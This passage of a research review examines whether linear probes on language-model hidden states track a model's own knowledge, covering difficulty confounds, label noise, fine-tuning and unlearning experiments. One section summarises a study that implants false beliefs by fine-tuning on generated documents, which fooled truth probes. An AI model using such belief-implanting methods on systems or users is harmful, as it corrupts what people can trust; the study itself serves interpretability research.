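Comparing the self-probe with a cross-model probe doesn't fully solve this problem. When predictions based on difficulty are wrong more often than right, a probe that tracks difficulty closely will do worse than one that tracks it loosely. A's self-probe could therefore outperform the cross-model probe because A's hidden states represent difficulty less clearly than B's.

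A difference in ability doesn't always have this effect. The effect depends on how A's odds of success compare with B's at each level of difficulty. On easy questions, A's odds are 19 to 1 and B's are 9 to 1, a ratio of about 2.1. On hard questions, they are 2 to 3 and 1 to 9, a ratio of 6. When the models disagree, these ratios are also the odds that A, not B, is right. Those odds are higher on hard questions, so difficulty helps to predict which model is right.

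If the ratio were the same at every level, difficulty would stay at 0.50 however much better A was. The Rasch model, a simple form of item response theory, has this property. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is the ability of whoever is answering and β is the difficulty of the question. The ratio of A's odds to B's is then e^(θ_A − θ_B), which doesn't depend on β. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) fits this model to the answers of many language models to estimate how hard each question is. Researchers could use such estimates to check whether one model wins a larger share of the disagreements as questions get harder. If it does, 0.5 is the wrong baseline for that pair.

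### The reply about distribution shift

Another objection is that disagreement questions tend to be near the limit of what a model can answer, so their hidden states may differ from those of ordinary questions, and this shift might favour self-probes for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues consider this objection in an appendix. They reply that a general shift should damage self-probes and cross-model probes about equally, but the cross-model probes got much worse and the self-probes kept an advantage.

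The reply is a good answer to the claim that these questions are harder for every probe. It is less convincing against a shift that affects the two kinds of probe differently, since it assumes that no such shift occurs. It also doesn't address the worked example, where the cross-model probe falls from 0.90 to 0.25 and the self-probe only to 0.50, an unequal drop that a misleading signal from B would produce.

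Selecting only disagreement questions directly reverses what B's success indicates about A, but it affects other information about the question only indirectly.

### Errors in the labels

A disagreement test depends on two labels per question, one for each model, and an error in either can create a false disagreement. Ashuach and colleagues take each label from a single greedy answer, but in practice greedy decoding doesn't always give the same output. Servers process many requests together, which slightly changes the arithmetic and can reverse the ranking of two almost equally likely tokens.

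In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave an unchanged Qwen3-8B the same 200 maths problems twice, and 7.5% of the answers switched between right and wrong. In a separate test, 8% switched when they sent 64 requests at a time and 2% when they sent one at a time. On a set of 1,163 problems that included many near the limit of the model's ability, 18.9% switched. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports lower rates, with 1.2% to 2.3% of outcomes changing when four models repeated a set of school-level maths problems. The rate is probably low for factual answers too, because they are short and give small numerical differences fewer chances to change the text.

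Even a low rate of label errors matters in a disagreement test. Suppose each label in the first worked example has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. About 78 of the 820 agreement questions would then be mislabeled as disagreements, while about 163 of the 180 real disagreements would still be labeled as disagreements. Nearly a third of the test questions would be false disagreements. With a 2% error rate, the share would be about 16%.

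If the errors are random, chance decides which model appears to be right on a false disagreement, and no probe can predict it. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for the effect of random errors. If each label has probability p of being flipped,

observed AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p.

When 32% of the labels are coin tosses, about 16% are wrong. A true AUROC of 0.75 would then be measured as roughly 0.67. Random errors pull every probe's AUROC towards 0.5, so they shrink a self-probe advantage and can't create one. The real factual advantage may be somewhat larger than the measured one.

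Systematic grading errors are more worrying. Ashuach and colleagues grade factual answers by matching text. If the answer key lists "United Kingdom" but not "Britain", two models that give the same correct answer in different words can receive opposite grades. A model that lists several candidates may also get credit for a guess, and one that starts with a long preamble may reach the 32-token limit before it answers. These patterns are specific to each model, so its hidden states may help predict them. This would give the self-probe a real advantage unrelated to stored facts.

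Such errors can change which method looks best. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared ways of estimating a model's uncertainty under different automatic graders. Perplexity, a measure based on token probabilities, was among the top three methods in 12.5% of cases under their reference grading, but in 44.4% when they chose the grader that favoured it. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares automatic grades with human judgements of 900 answers. Graders that require close agreement with the reference answer erred mostly by marking acceptable answers as hallucinations.

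Both problems have practical remedies. Xu and colleagues drew 128 random answers to each problem and used the share that was correct, with a margin around one half so that small changes didn't count as a change of state. Only 0.8% of the problems in the difficult set changed state, compared with 18.9% under greedy decoding. A disagreement test could similarly keep only questions that one model usually gets right and the other usually gets wrong. For grading, Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend calculating the AUROC separately under several judge models and prompts, then averaging. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC could reach 0.04, which is larger than the average self-probe advantage on factual questions, and using four judges roughly halved it.

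### Comparing a model's scores with each other

Researchers can avoid a misleading cross-model probe by using only the two models' self-probes. They take the average score A's self-probe gives to the questions only A gets right and subtract its average on those only B gets right. They then do the same with B's self-probe, swapping the two sets of questions. Averaging the two differences removes most of the effect of shared difficulty, just as the difficulty score's AUROCs of 0.39 and 0.61 in the example with unequal models average 0.50.

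In the 2022 experiment on P(IK), both differences were positive and averaged about 0.06, which is a good result on this test. The self-probes of Ashuach and colleagues averaged about 0.54, which also suggests something beyond shared difficulty. That comparison is rougher because the published figures may not weight both directions of each pair equally.

The effect of difficulty doesn't fully cancel if one probe tracks difficulty much more closely than the other. The method also can't rule out broad strengths and weaknesses by topic, which each self-probe can learn from its own model's grades. Controlling for this still requires a probe that trains on the same grades but reads other hidden states.

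### Using a third model or an encoder

That other probe can read a third model's hidden states instead of B's. If this model, C, is as accurate as A and B and its results are independent of theirs within each difficulty group, it is right equally often on the questions only A gets right and those only B gets right. Signs of C's success then can't systematically mislead a probe on these questions. A probe that used only difficulty and C's correctness would have an AUROC of 0.50, so the difficulty-only self-probe from the worked example would lose its false advantage of 0.25.

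Real models are not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, especially when they are accurate or share features. Two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. If C were closely related to B, signs of C's success would still lead the probe to wrong predictions. If C were closely related to A, those signs would help the probe predict correctly, and the comparison would understate what is specific to A. The best choice for C is a strong model about equally related to A and B.

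A sentence encoder avoids the problem in another way, because it doesn't answer questions and so has no success of its own for a probe to detect. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), an even simpler control, a linear probe on the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens before the model's layers process them), matched the models' own performance on tasks that seemed to require introspection. But a weak encoder can make the self-probe look better than it should, as sBERT may have done. A self-probe that beats both a strong encoder and an unrelated third model is more convincing than one that beats only one of them.

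### Adding the self-probe to a regression

Researchers can also keep all the questions and control for difficulty statistically. They first measure how many other models answer each question correctly. They then fit a logistic regression for the target's correctness:

log odds that the target is right = b₀ + b₁d + b₂c + b₃s

Here d is the other models' success rate, c is the score of a cross-model or encoder probe trained on the target's grades, and s is the self-probe's score. All scores must come from questions the probes were not trained on. If s improves the predictions of a regression that already includes d and c, the self-probe has information that d and c lack. The regression doesn't need a special subset of questions, so selection can't make B's signal hurt the cross-model probe's predictions.

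d must exclude the target model's own result. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, measure difficulty for each of eight models using the other seven. Even among maths problems that a model had answered correctly, its answers varied more across rewordings of the problems that were harder for other models, with average rank correlations of 0.42 and 0.55 on two datasets. A signal that looks like a model's private uncertainty can therefore contain a lot of information about shared difficulty.

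If the difficulty measure includes the outcome under test, controlling for difficulty removes part of the effect that researchers are looking for. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), a study of multilingual models, acknowledges this in its own analysis and treats the adjusted result as a lower bound.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison, but for the model's behaviour instead of its correctness. Over 11,000 trials, a regression that included the model's confidence had a pseudo-R² of 0.241, compared with 0.141 for one that included question difficulty (higher is better). Adding difficulty to the regression with confidence raised the pseudo-R² only to 0.242. For a correctness probe, the important comparison is instead how much the self-probe improves a regression that already includes difficulty.

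The main weakness is that d is a coarse measure of difficulty, with only eight possible values when there are seven other models. The self-probe can therefore improve the regression by measuring difficulty more finely, even if it has no information specific to the target. Adding more models makes d finer, and a strong cross-model probe can capture some of the remaining variation in difficulty. The control also removes any knowledge that the target shares with the other models, so a null result would mean only that the self-probe adds nothing beyond what they have in common.

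### Estimating how much is specific to one model

A small self-probe advantage could mean that the probe misses most of the model-specific information, or that there is little to find. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, estimate how much there is to find in a related setting. They measured how 12 model configurations behaved in nine evaluations, such as how often each one abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. For each model and evaluation, they calculated

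model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

where r_pool is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models. The noise ceiling c is the correlation that a perfect predictor could reach, given the noise in the measurements. Without it, random variation would look like a difference between models.

The share was about 0.04 for accuracy across academic subjects, where the other models' average reached about 98% of the highest possible correlation. It was as high as about 0.97 for some evaluations of whether AI agents follow policies. These figures depend on which models are in the pool and on the estimated ceilings, so Blandfort and Pawar use them mainly to rank evaluations. The share is an upper bound on self-knowledge, since a model may differ from others in ways it has no information about.

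The 0.04 doesn't carry over to single trivia questions, because averaging over a whole subject hides differences in which facts two models have stored. But researchers could calculate the same share for single questions by sampling each model's answers repeatedly, which would also let them estimate the noise ceiling. An advantage of 0.02 would mean something very different if the model-specific share were 5% than if it were 40%.

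Blandfort and Pawar also tested whether models' predictions about themselves add anything to the other models' average. When a model saw the exact test questions and predicted its own rates, the partial correlation was 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). They caution that a positive result is necessary but not sufficient for self-knowledge, because general information missing from the other models' average can also produce one. The same caution applies when a self-probe improves a regression.

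## Adding knowledge and checking whether the probe score rises

Researchers can also test a probe by teaching the model a fact it lacked, asking the same question again, and checking whether the probe's score has risen. The prompt, the question's obscurity and its difficulty for other models all stay the same, so any change in the score must come from the model's weights.

A higher score doesn't prove that the probe detected the new fact, because fine-tuning changes many things about a model. Some of those changes could raise the score even if the model hadn't learned the answer, so much of the work in such an experiment goes into controlling for them.

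### The protocol

A full version of the experiment has five steps:

1. Choose facts that the model gets wrong, and randomly divide them into a set to teach and a set to leave out.
2. Fit the probe to the original model's hidden states on other questions, then freeze it, so that w and b no longer change.
3. Record the probe's score and the model's accuracy on both sets.
4. Fine-tune the model on text that contains the facts in the first set, worded differently from the test questions.
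5. Ask all the questions again, and compute the new scores with the frozen probe.

The result is a difference between two changes:

effect = (average change in score on taught questions) − (average change in score on untaught questions)

If the average probe score rose from 0.30 to 0.55 on taught questions and from 0.30 to 0.40 on untaught ones, the effect of teaching the answers would be 0.15. The other 0.10 of the rise on taught questions would be a general effect of training, which raised scores on both sets.

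Freezing the probe matters because a new probe would learn from the new grades. If all the taught facts were about rivers, the new probe could learn to give every river question a higher score.

Researchers also have to measure accuracy on the untaught questions. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on new individuals quickly damages what it had learned about others. If the untaught set includes facts that the model used to know, their probe scores should fall as the model forgets them. Subtracting that fall from the change on the taught questions would make the effect of teaching look larger than it is.

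### KEEN's test

In 2024, Gottesman and Geva ran a version of this experiment with KEEN, their probe that estimates how much a model knows about an entity from its name alone. They took 20 entities from their test set and retrieved paragraphs about each from its Wikipedia page. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA2 7B on each entity, using LoRA to train less than 0.5% of the model's parameters. For each copy, they used the probe from before fine-tuning to score the entity that copy was trained on and 256 others.

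Accuracy on questions about the taught entities rose by 0.16 on average, and the KEEN score rose by 0.18. KEEN scores for the other entities stayed about the same, although the models' accuracy on them fell.

This is good evidence that a probe can respond to changes in one particular model. The entity's fame and the prompt were the same before and after fine-tuning, so neither can explain the rise. But KEEN gives one score per entity, so the result doesn't show that a probe can detect whether the model has learned a specific fact.

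The score also rose somewhat more than expected. Across entities in an unaltered model, KEEN's scores vary less than accuracy does, so an accuracy gain of 0.16 would normally go with a smaller increase in the score. The excess could easily be noise, given only 20 entities and a handful of questions about each. Or the score could have risen partly because the model had seen the name many times during fine-tuning.

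### Putting the answer in the prompt

A simpler way to give a model information is to put it in the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues did this with the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Their 52-billion-parameter model gave the question a P(IK) of 18%. When they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, even though they had trained P(IK) only on questions without articles.

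The same pattern held across TriviaQA. Adding a relevant article raised the average P(IK), and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer was easier to find. On maths word problems, P(IK) generally rose as more of a worked solution was shown, but fell when the hint came from a different problem. P(IK) therefore responded to whether the added text was useful, not just to the length of the prompt.

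This doesn't show that P(IK) tracks stored knowledge, because the weights were the same with and without the article. Only the prompt changed, and anyone reading it could predict that the question had become easier. A probe on a different model's hidden states could probably predict the same rise. In Seo and colleagues' terms, the article adds question-side information.

### Other reasons the score could rise

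After fine-tuning, the probe score could rise because the model has stored the correct answer, stored any answer at all, or become familiar with the name. Comparing the effects of different training texts can distinguish between these explanations. The table gives the expected change in score on a question that the model couldn't answer before.

| Training text | If the probe detects a correct stored answer | If it detects any stored answer | If it detects a familiar name |
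|---|---|---|---|
| The entity, with the true answer | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| The entity, with a false answer | No change | Rises | Rises |
| The entity, with the answer left out | No change | No change | Rises |
| Other entities only | No change | No change | No change |

KEEN's test covers the first and last rows, where all three explanations make the same predictions.

Familiarity is worth taking seriously because a model's answers about its own knowledge can shift without the model learning anything new. Ferrando and colleagues tested whether their "known" and "unknown" directions affect a model's yes-or-no answers about its knowledge of an entity. Adding the "unknown" direction at a familiar name made "yes" less likely relative to "no", and adding the "known" direction at an unfamiliar name made "yes" slightly more likely.

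To control for familiarity, researchers could train one copy of the model on text that includes the answer and another on text that mentions the entity just as often but leaves the answer out. A text about Napoleon could cover his marriages and his exile without naming the military academy he attended. If the score on the academy question rose as much in both copies, the probe would be detecting familiarity with the name.

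This control needs a probe that reads the whole question, such as the one in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025). That probe reads the hidden state at the end of prompts that name both an entity and a relation, such as the director of a film. Including the relation matters because Gemma 2 2B knew some facts but had forgotten others for 1,865 of the 3,669 entities studied. The probe separated known from forgotten facts with an AUROC of about 0.90.

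That figure probably overstates how well the probe would do on ordinary questions. Tamoyan and colleagues called a fact known if most of the answer's tokens were among the model's top 500 predictions, and forgotten if most ranked near the bottom of its vocabulary, so the two groups were far apart. Some relations may also be easier than others for any model. The answer-omitted control would remove the second problem because the question would be the same in both copies.

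### When the hidden states move

A frozen probe works only if the model continues to represent information in roughly the same way. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) shows that hidden states can drift as a model continues training, so existing probes get worse at reading them. A frozen probe could therefore miss a fact the model has learned, or its score could change when the model has learned nothing relevant.

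The same paper describes a remedy. The researchers took the hidden states for the same inputs before and after the additional training, then fitted an affine map between them, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant. This restored the probes' performance in all nine cases they tried. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the drift. For a correctness probe, the corrected score would be

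score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·(Ah′ + c) + b))

where h′ is the new hidden state, and the matrix A and vector c convert it to the old coordinates. Researchers should fit A and c on questions unrelated to the taught facts. If they used the taught questions, the map could learn to turn each new hidden state back into the old one, which would hide the effect they were looking for.

A probe can keep working despite drift. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. They then fine-tuned the model on HotpotQA, which made it much more likely to invent answers. The original probes still had a high AUROC on the fine-tuned model without any adjustment. But this doesn't show that a probe's score follows new knowledge, because the labels, like those in the SelfAware dataset, don't depend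 on the model.

The position a probe reads may also matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for information about a text's authorship. Probes that read positions within the text changed little after post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even probes trained separately for each version of the model often did worse after post-training. This happened in four of six model families on at least one set of texts. Most correctness probes read the end of the question, so they may be more exposed to this problem than KEEN, which reads the end of a name.

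Untaught questions are a good control for drift only if they resemble the taught ones. Fine-tuning on capital cities could shift the hidden states for every question about capitals but not for questions about films. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) has a useful design for this. The researchers fine-tuned models on a mix of facts they already knew and facts they didn't, then tested them on other known facts of the same kinds. They also trained versions only on facts the models already knew. A probe experiment could use such a version to measure how much scores move when the training has the usual format but contains no new facts.

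### Teaching the model something false

A correctness probe should give a low score when the model is about to answer wrongly. But if the model has learned a false birthplace for an obscure footballer, it may have learned nothing else that contradicts the error. It could then retrieve the false birthplace in the same way as a true one, and a probe that detects successful retrieval would give a high score.

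Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran the closest available experiment. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on documents that treated a false claim as true, such as the claim that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, and another model generated documents consistent with that description. They mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web documents for training, and usually implanted one claim at a time.

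To test the result, they trained linear probes to separate true from false answers to 200 general-knowledge questions, then applied them to the implanted claims. For most kinds of claim, the probes usually classified the false claim as true and the true one it replaced as false. The main exceptions were false claims that conflicted with basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

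Slocum and colleagues trained these probes on the model after it had learned the false claim, and the probes read a question together with a proposed answer. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test a frozen pre-generation probe, but it makes it likely that such a probe's score would also rise when a model learns a plausible falsehood. A rise would be evidence against the probe detecting correctness, but it would be consistent with the probe detecting whether the model has an answer stored.

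Prompts that told the model to accept the false claims also misled the probes for most kinds of claim, although the model often abandoned those claims when challenged. Kadavath and colleagues found that incorrect worked solutions in the prompt partly misled P(IK), though the score stayed lower than with correct solutions.

Slocum and colleagues also looked for any linear difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. They taught 20 false facts and 20 true ones to Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they hadn't taught it. They trained probes to separate true from false statements on all but one of the 60 topics, then tested them on the remaining topic. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, but failed on all the false claims about events after the model's training data ended and on three of the five about earlier events.

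A successful probe in this test doesn't necessarily show that the model disbelieves the claim. The generated documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have picked up traces of that style. Including implanted true facts helps control for this, so a correctness-probe experiment should include them too.

### Injected facts and naturally learned ones

Researchers usually fit a correctness probe to facts the model learned during its original training, then test it on facts they added by fine-tuning. If the model represents the two kinds of fact differently, the probe could fail the test even though it tracks knowledge from the original training well.

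Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, found such a difference in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Their probe detects memorised text and doesn't predict correctness. They trained it to separate passages the model had memorised, such as the opening of the MIT software licence, from paraphrases it hadn't. The probe also worked on memorised passages it hadn't been trained on, with an accuracy of up to 0.99.

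They then fine-tuned the model to memorise a new string until the average log-probability of its tokens was above −0.3, or a typical probability of more than 74% per token. The model did memorise the string, since its log-probability was −0.007 before they erased it again. However, the probe scored the string at 0.500, exactly chance, at every depth except one, where it scored 0.521.

They also injected five strings at once to test whether the strings shared a distinct signal. A probe trained on some of the strings and tested on the others reached 0.514, below the 0.683 reached by a control that separated two sets of unmemorised decoys. The injected strings therefore had no detectable signal in common.

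If a model learns to answer a question but the frozen probe's score stays flat, the result is hard to interpret. The probe may not track knowledge, or the model may have stored the new fact in a form the probe was not trained to detect. One could check by training a second probe on half of the injected facts and testing it on the other half. If the second probe worked and the frozen one didn't, the model probably represents injected facts differently from those it already knew.

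Rupa and Andy caution against concluding much more from their result. Memorising a string is different from learning a fact well enough to answer questions about it, and LLaMA2 7B, where KEEN's frozen probe did respond to injected information, is about 100 times larger than Pythia-70M. The training text may also matter. The KEEN experiment used ordinary Wikipedia prose, but Slocum and colleagues found that models used implanted claims much more broadly after training on varied documents than after training on paraphrases of a single description. Training on varied documents would probably be a fairer test of whether a probe tracks new knowledge.

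Another option is to use public training data instead of injecting facts. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared facts from the training data of the open model OLMo 2 with facts about events after its release cutoff. For the 7-billion-parameter version, linear probes scored 80% and 83% on two sets of seen facts, but 61% and 64% on two sets of unseen ones. The seen and unseen sets contain different questions, so their difficulty could also differ. Ye and colleagues also removed every unseen question that any of three model sizes had answered correctly, which made the unseen sets harder by design.

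### Following the same questions through training

Models also gain knowledge during their original training, and some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. Tamoyan and colleagues probed Pythia 1.4B every 5,000 steps, from the untrained model to step 143,000. The probes started no better than the baseline but improved early in training. This result fits both hypotheses, because an untrained model has neither stored facts nor a useful representation of a question's topic or obscurity.

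Comparing probe performance before and after fine-tuning has the same limitation. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) found that fine-tuning a small share of a model's parameters made linear probes better at detecting hallucinations on TriviaQA but worse on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. AUROC measures how well a probe's scores rank the whole set of questions, so a change in it doesn't show whether the score rose on the ones the model had learned to answer.

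Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, examined more directly how learning affects a model's self-assessment. They asked each model whether it could answer a question correctly, and used the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as its score. Fine-tuning on facts raised accuracy in all seven models but lowered the AUROC of these judgements in six.

In a separate experiment, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA questions raised its accuracy on those questions from 0.680 to 0.874, but lowered the AUROC of its judgements from 0.702 to 0.458, slightly worse than chance. Part of the fall may have come from the change in which questions the model still got wrong, but the judgements clearly didn't reflect the model's new knowledge. A linear probe might do better, because a model's hidden state can contain information that its yes-or-no answer doesn't use.

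Fu and colleagues responded by training the judgement on several checkpoints saved while the model was learning. The same question could then be labelled "wrong" at an early checkpoint and "correct" at a later one. A predictor that used only the question would give it the same score both times, so it couldn't fit both labels. This training improved the models' judgements about updated knowledge.

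The same design would suit a linear probe. With one fixed model, researchers can only compare pre-generation probe scores between different questions, but with several checkpoints they could compare the same question's score before and after the model learned the answer. They would still need untaught questions at each checkpoint, because the probe could otherwise learn to detect later checkpoints and raise every score. No published study appears to have tested a frozen, question-level correctness probe across such a series of checkpoints with controls for familiarity and false facts.

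## Removing knowledge and checking whether the probe score falls

Researchers can also make a model lose a fact and check whether the probe's score falls. They usually use unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge, such as private details or hazardous biology. The result is harder to interpret than when a model learns a fact, because a model that stops giving the right answer may not have lost the fact. It may still encode the fact internally without outputting it, which is called suppression.

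### What a probe should do in each case

A correctness probe is trained on grades of a model's answers, and in an ordinary model those grades mostly match what the model has stored. We therefore can't tell from training whether the probe predicts if the answer will be correct or detects the stored fact. Suppressing a fact distinguishes these possibilities, because the model still stores the fact but answers incorrectly. The table gives the expected probe score on a question that most models can answer.

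| State of the model | If the probe forecasts the answer | If it detects the stored fact | If it reads general difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the fact and gives it | High | High | High |
| Suppresses the fact | Low | High | High |
| Has lost the fact | Low | Low | High |
| Never learned the fact | Low | Low | High |

If the probe score stays high after unlearning, the model may have retained the fact, or the probe may never have depended on that fact. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing the probe on a model known to lack the fact.

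Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, show mathematically how suppression can happen. A model turns its final hidden state h into one number per token, V = Wh + b, and then into probabilities:

P(token i) = e^(V_i) / (sum of e^(V_j) over all tokens j)

If moving h along some direction v adds the same amount to every V_i, the extra factor cancels in the fraction and the output stays the same, although a linear probe could still measure h's position along v. If the amounts differ from a constant by at most ε, the information about the fact that reaches the next token is at most ε² times the variance of the signal along v. The information in h has a lower bound that doesn't depend on W, so a model's hidden state could still contain a fact when its output carries almost no information about it.

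To see whether this happens in practice, Reisizadeh and colleagues tested several common unlearning methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the chosen text less likely. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a more stable variant. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the hidden states for the chosen text towards a random direction. For each layer of an unlearned model, the researchers trained a new output decoder on 80% of the chosen text and tested it on the rest.

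On a set of news articles, NPO reduced the model's score for word-for-word recall from 56.3 to 0.3, but the decoders still recovered much of the text from several layers. When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, the NPO model answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. RMU had appeared effective when tested with linear probes in earlier work, but the decoders also recovered hazardous biology information from the RMU model's hidden states, so a low linear-probe score is weak evidence that a fact is gone.

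The decoders were trained on part of the forgotten material, so they may have guessed some answers from what they learned there. Running the same decoders on a model trained the same way but without that material would show how much they can guess.

### Forgetting that KEEN's score missed

KEEN provides an accidental example of suppression. When Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned copies of LLaMA2 7B on single entities, accuracy on other entities fell but their KEEN scores hardly changed. They examined one copy, trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on Wikipedia passages about a man named Adil Shamoo, and selected 85 other entities for which accuracy had fallen but the score hadn't. Average accuracy on these fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average KEEN score rose from 0.46 to 0.49. Because they selected the entities this way, these figures are weak evidence of how often this happens.

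They suspected that the information was still in the intermediate layers and that the later layers had stopped using it. To test this, they used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one point in a model's computation to another and lets the computation continue from there. They ran two versions:

- In the first, they gave the fine-tuned model a question and copied the hidden states at the entity's name from an intermediate layer into the second-to-last layer of the same model. The name's hidden states thus skipped the layers in between. Accuracy rose by 0.24 on average, to within 0.01 of its level before fine-tuning.
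- In the second, they copied the hidden states at every position into the second-to-last layer of the original model, so the original model finished the computation. Accuracy rose by 0.27, to within 0.03 of its earlier level.

For the entity "The Deep", accuracy had dropped from 0.71 to 0 while the score rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. Both kinds of patching restored accuracy to 0.71.

The recovery is probably somewhat overstated, because the patched models had four attempts at each question and the unpatched models had one. Gottesman and Geva patched from each of layers 20 to 23 and counted a question as correct if any of the four attempts gave the right answer. For the entity "Recovery", accuracy was 0.17 before fine-tuning, 0 afterwards, and 0.50 or 0.67 with patching. Giving the original model four attempts too would show how much of the gain comes from the extra chances.

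Gottesman and Geva conclude that KEEN's score reflects what the intermediate layers encode about an entity, which the later layers may not use. The score therefore poorly predicts the model's answers after this kind of training. For these 85 entities, it was about twice the model's actual accuracy, so a system that relied on it would have trusted the model far too often.

The difficulty hypothesis also predicts a steady score, because fine-tuning doesn't change how famous an entity is. Patching shows that the information survived, but not that the score depended on it. KEEN's score rose for entities that the model had been taught, which is evidence that it doesn't measure only fame. But Gottesman and Geva didn't test an entity whose facts had disappeared, where the two explanations would predict different scores.

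### Models whose internal state is known

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested several ways of telling whether knowledge has been removed or suppressed, using models for which the right verdict was known in advance. The models were GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Qwen3-0.6B (596 million). Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each one a birth city from a list of 12. The models were meant to learn and then forget the cities of 48 people, and to learn and keep those of another 60. Kaleem never taught them the cities of the remaining 48.

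Three kinds of model served as reference points:

- One model learned all the taught facts and never went through unlearning.
- A never-taught reference started from the same base model and trained for the same number of epochs, but only on the 60 people whose cities the models were meant to keep. Kaleem trained three copies with different random seeds.
- The suppressed models learned all the taught facts and then went through NPO, but with their lower layers frozen. The hidden states in those layers stayed identical to those of the model that knew the facts, so whatever they encoded about the cities was still there.

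Unlearning can damage a model generally, so Kaleem compared models that met the same three conditions. Each had to answer at most 15% of the forgotten questions correctly, keep at least 80% of its accuracy on the retained people, and stay within a limit on general damage to its language modelling.

In this study, AUROC instead means the chance that a random forgotten person scores higher in the model under test than a random forgotten person does in the never-taught reference. A value of 0.5 means the measure doesn't distinguish the two models.

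The models' answers barely distinguished the suppressed models from the reference, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58 even when Kaleem reworded the questions. Linear probes at the last layer did much better, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89. Scores for the other copies of the reference stayed close to 0.5, so random variation between training runs doesn't explain the difference.

Kaleem then applied the probes to models that had gone through NPO or RMU with no layers frozen, and measured how quickly each model relearned the facts. To do this, Kaleem fine-tuned the model on half of the people it had been trained to forget and measured the gain in accuracy on the other half, about whom a model that had never learned the facts would have nothing to recover. Kaleem compared this gain with the gain from fine-tuning on people the model had never seen.

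| Model compared with the never-taught reference | Probe for the city | Relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed, both base models | 0.81–0.89 | 0.65–0.80 |
| NPO, GPT-2 Small | 0.52–0.61 | 0.61–0.69 |
| NPO, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.57–0.62 | 0.58–0.61 |
| RMU, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The probes could barely detect the forgotten facts in the unlearned models. On Qwen3, they predicted the right city for 11% to 17% of the forgotten people after NPO and 10% after RMU, compared with 10% in the reference model. But models unlearned with either method relearned the facts faster than the reference model did. Kaleem concludes that the methods removed the part of the information that a linear probe can read, but not whatever makes relearning fast.

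The conflict is clearest for RMU, although the evidence comes from a single run that only just met the criteria for comparison. For NPO on Qwen3, the two AUROC ranges in the table are nearly the same. A gap appears only when Kaleem rescales each measure so that the reference is 0 and the model that knows the facts is 1. The probes then score 0.01 to 0.11, and relearning scores 0.70 to 0.84. Kaleem warns that the relearning scale is unstable when its two endpoints are close together.

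The unlearned Qwen3 models also gave the correct city a lower probability than the never-taught reference did. The reference's average log-probability for the correct city was −11.4, or a typical probability of about 1 in 90,000. The average was about −70 in the suppressed models, and after RMU it was about 8 lower than in the reference. A model that never learned where someone was born should not rate the true city as especially unlikely, so unlearning seems to have taught these models to avoid the right answer, which is different from not knowing it.

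These probes predict which of 12 cities a person was born in, not whether the model will answer correctly. A city probe could score well even on a model that always answers wrongly, and predicting correctness doesn't require any information about which city is right. The AUROCs above therefore don't measure how well correctness probes perform.

Even so, the way Kaleem built the suppressed models shows that a correctness probe on a middle layer can't detect suppression that happens entirely above it. A probe fitted to one of the frozen layers before unlearning would have given every question exactly the same score afterwards, because the hidden states there didn't change. Accuracy on the forgotten questions, however, fell from 100% to 15% or less. In one suppressed version of Qwen3, Kaleem froze 27 of the 28 layers.

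### The closest tests of a correctness probe

No published study appears to have reported how a correctness probe's scores on the same questions change after unlearning, though two studies come close.

Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, wanted to train correctness probes for models that get nearly every available question right, which leaves few errors to learn from. They used gradient ascent to make three models worse at easy science questions, fitted probes to the weakened models, and applied those probes to the original models on much harder questions. Some of the probes read the hidden state before the model answered.

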